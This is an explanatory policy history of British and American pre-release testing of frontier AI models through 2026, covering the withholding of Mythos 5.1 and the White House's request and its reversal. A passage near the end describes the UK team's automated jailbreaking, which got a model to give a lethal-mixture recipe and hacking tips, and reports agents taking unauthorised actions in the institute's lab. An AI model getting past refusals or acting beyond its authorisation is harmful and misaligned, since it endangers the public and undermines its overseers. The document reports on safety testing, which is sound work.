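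These scores are now only of historical interest. In April 2026 British testers reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to finish their simulated network attack, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

Both institutes kept testing for OpenAI and Anthropic after their governments renamed them in 2025. That September, OpenAI reported that the American testers had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, while the British had worked on its safeguards against biological misuse. This was closer to a division of labour than the 2024 tests had been.

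### Washington arranges its own early access

By 2026 the American government wanted early access to more models. In May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had updated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

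Trump's Executive Order 14409 followed in June. Under it, companies may give the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. Officials finished the detailed framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. At a meeting on 4 August, they told a handful of companies that it would never be published. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that some in the industry worried that firms outside the meeting would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. The secrecy also kept the public from knowing whether the framework had a rule about sharing models with allies.

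This was formally similar to Britain's own voluntary testing, but the two governments differed in what they could do to a company that displeased them.

In June, the US government put temporary export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access to end the dispute, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 in July. That month, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that has faced such restrictions will think carefully before declining a voluntary review.

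Britain had nothing comparable to threaten. On 3 August its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Paul Sandle of Reuters that the government would consider regulation if voluntary testing stopped being enough to protect the public. He also said that the British institute had early access to almost every frontier model developed by Western companies, and that no other country except the United States had this access. He called this "really, really unique," but his claim stopped being true about four weeks later.

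### The models Britain did not see in September 2026

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners in Project Glasswing, a group it had formed around the original Mythos model. The Financial Times reported that the company had not given the model to the British institute before launch, though comparable American organisations had received it. The newspaper called this the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, which can only be true if the slow start of early 2024 is excluded.

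Anthropic gave no explanation. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider shift toward protectionism among American companies. The government was more careful in public. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

People outside the government were less restrained. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, thought Washington increasingly treated its lead in AI as a security asset and might see a British-led network of institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relied on the institute for more than two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, saw a "worrying precedent" for safety because he thought the British had more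 testing capacity than the Americans. The Next Web, which collected these reactions, suggested waiting for the next launch to see whether Anthropic's decision was an exception.

The next launches came on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Trump and the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, met at the United Nations the same day. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until the American government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, sets out what each side said:

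- A senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to review the models first "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.
- A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.
- Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, though Anthropic had written when it launched Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the American government to reach more domestic and international partners.
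- Henry de Zoete, the British institute's director, acknowledged that it had not had access to the Anthropic model.

The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked it to the releases of 22 September, but Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier. Either the White House made the request before the Mythos 5.1 launch or Anthropic guessed what officials would want.

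British testers had GPT-6 Astra before the public did. This is consistent with the standing policy the official described if the Americans had finished with the model before OpenAI sent it to London. The request concerned the order of testing, so Britain could in principle have gone second and still seen every model before release.

A government that tests second may get no time with the model before launch. Suppose a company gives the American government a model 30 days before launch and officials use all 30. To give the British two weeks as well, the company would have to hand over the model earlier or delay a product that its rivals are racing to match. Testing in parallel would avoid the problem, but the request ruled that out.

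The White House's stated reason was to protect American systems before partners received the models, as Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported. This makes some sense, because a model that finds software flaws quickly is dangerous in the wrong hands, and a government that gets it early can repair its own networks before anyone attacks them.

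This justifies a head start over the public much better than a head start over British testers. Under the terms they accepted in 2023, British testers use a model on the company's computers and never hold a copy that someone could steal. British networks also need repairing. Geoffrey Irving, by then the institute's former chief scientist, told the Guardian in October that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, letting an ally's testers query a model adds little risk.

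### The reversal in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give the British institute early access without getting into trouble at home. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately answered questions about it.

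Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, drew on the same report and credited private lobbying by Narayan. He wrote that the decision covered Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. He called the September request an order and a ban, while Politico and Reuters called it a request. "Request" is probably accurate, though the companies may not have felt much difference after the export restrictions in June.

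Britain could once more see models before the public, but the reports did not establish whether American agencies would still see them first. Washington could have restored British access while keeping first access for itself.

The two governments also did not settle their wider disagreement over self-regulation. Trump had recently presided as companies signed a self-regulation agreement, and Narayan was about to say in a London speech that the companies could not be left to regulate themselves. However, a new American AI task force had announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, and Reuters saw the reversal as part of a softer American attitude to international safety work. That shift in attitude may explain the reversal at least as well as Narayan's lobbying does.

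The American centre has since moved closer to the White House. By November it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), although the centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. The American scientists the British have worked with since 2024 may therefore have less say over what the two sides share.

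### What Britain can offer for its access

Britain does not legally require companies to submit models for testing. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and artists' rights, concluded from the Mythos 5.1 episode that an institute relying on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth", and argued that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Parliament could do this for models sold in Britain, but companies might then release them there later.

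A legal requirement to submit models for testing would also do little about the problem Britain faced in September 2026, when the American government was the obstacle. Under such a law, Britain could fine Anthropic for launching an untested model there, but it could not force the company to share a model that the American government had asked it to keep in the United States. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to American organisations anyway. Britain now needs the White House's consent, as well as the companies' goodwill, to get access to new models.

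Britain offers expertise in exchange, and it has money to pay for more. Bloomberg called the institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. AISI says it has put more than £15 million into research grants, on top of its in-house work. In November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced another £500 million in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). That sum also has to pay for cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, and the announcement did not specify the institute's share.

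The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, shows why a developer would rather have outside testers find a model's weaknesses before launch than have criminals find them afterward. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, leads a British team that attacks models. When one model refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, the team used its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts until the model gave a full recipe. The team also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

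A good tester finds things that embarrass the companies it tests. In August 2026 the institute's staff caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in its laboratory. A company that tires of such findings can stop supplying models, which gives the tester a reason to be lenient. There is no sign that the institute has been lenient, or that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in revenge. The White House's request is a simpler explanation. But a legal right of access would remove the tester's temptation to be lenient and the company's temptation to withhold models.

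Olson (2026), in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills*, argued in May that Britain was better placed than the United States to oversee AI. She had a case on expertise, but four months later one request from a White House office was enough to cut British experts off from the models they were meant to oversee.

On 30 November, Burnham offered the institute's help to other countries and asked the companies to work with it on new standards, which it would publish before the next G20 meeting in Miami. He told MPs that he wanted independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", to check how developers manage risks, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Testers working inside a company would see far more than testers limited to a chat window, but they would need the company's permission to be there.

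### How much of this goes back to 2023

Under Biden, Raimondo's officials signed the memorandum, accepted British results before they had access of their own, and tested two unreleased models alongside the British. None of them is known to have asked a company to keep a model from London. The September request came from Trump's officials, who had different views about allies and were dealing with far more dangerous models, so it is not evidence of the Biden administration's approach.

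The events of 2023 had left the two administrations in the same position. An American official in 2026 could have defended the request with the Bletchley testing statement, which made each government responsible for models developed in its own country and made sharing results conditional on safety. No one had written down that an ally's testers should see a model at the same time, and no one needed to while relations were good.

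The second institute also turned out to have a disadvantage for Britain. By 2026 it had helped give the US government enough testing capacity of its own to ask Britain to wait for access to new models. Without American testers, the White House would have needed the British ones more. But it could still have blocked access to the models, and a London hub serving many countries would have lost its access the same day.

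Yet British testing has lasted longer than most people would have predicted from such weak foundations. It has continued despite the revocation of Biden's executive order, changes of government in both countries, new names for both institutes and a White House request to hold models back. Burnham, a Labour prime minister, told MPs that Sunak deserved credit for founding the institute, which he called "a global asset".
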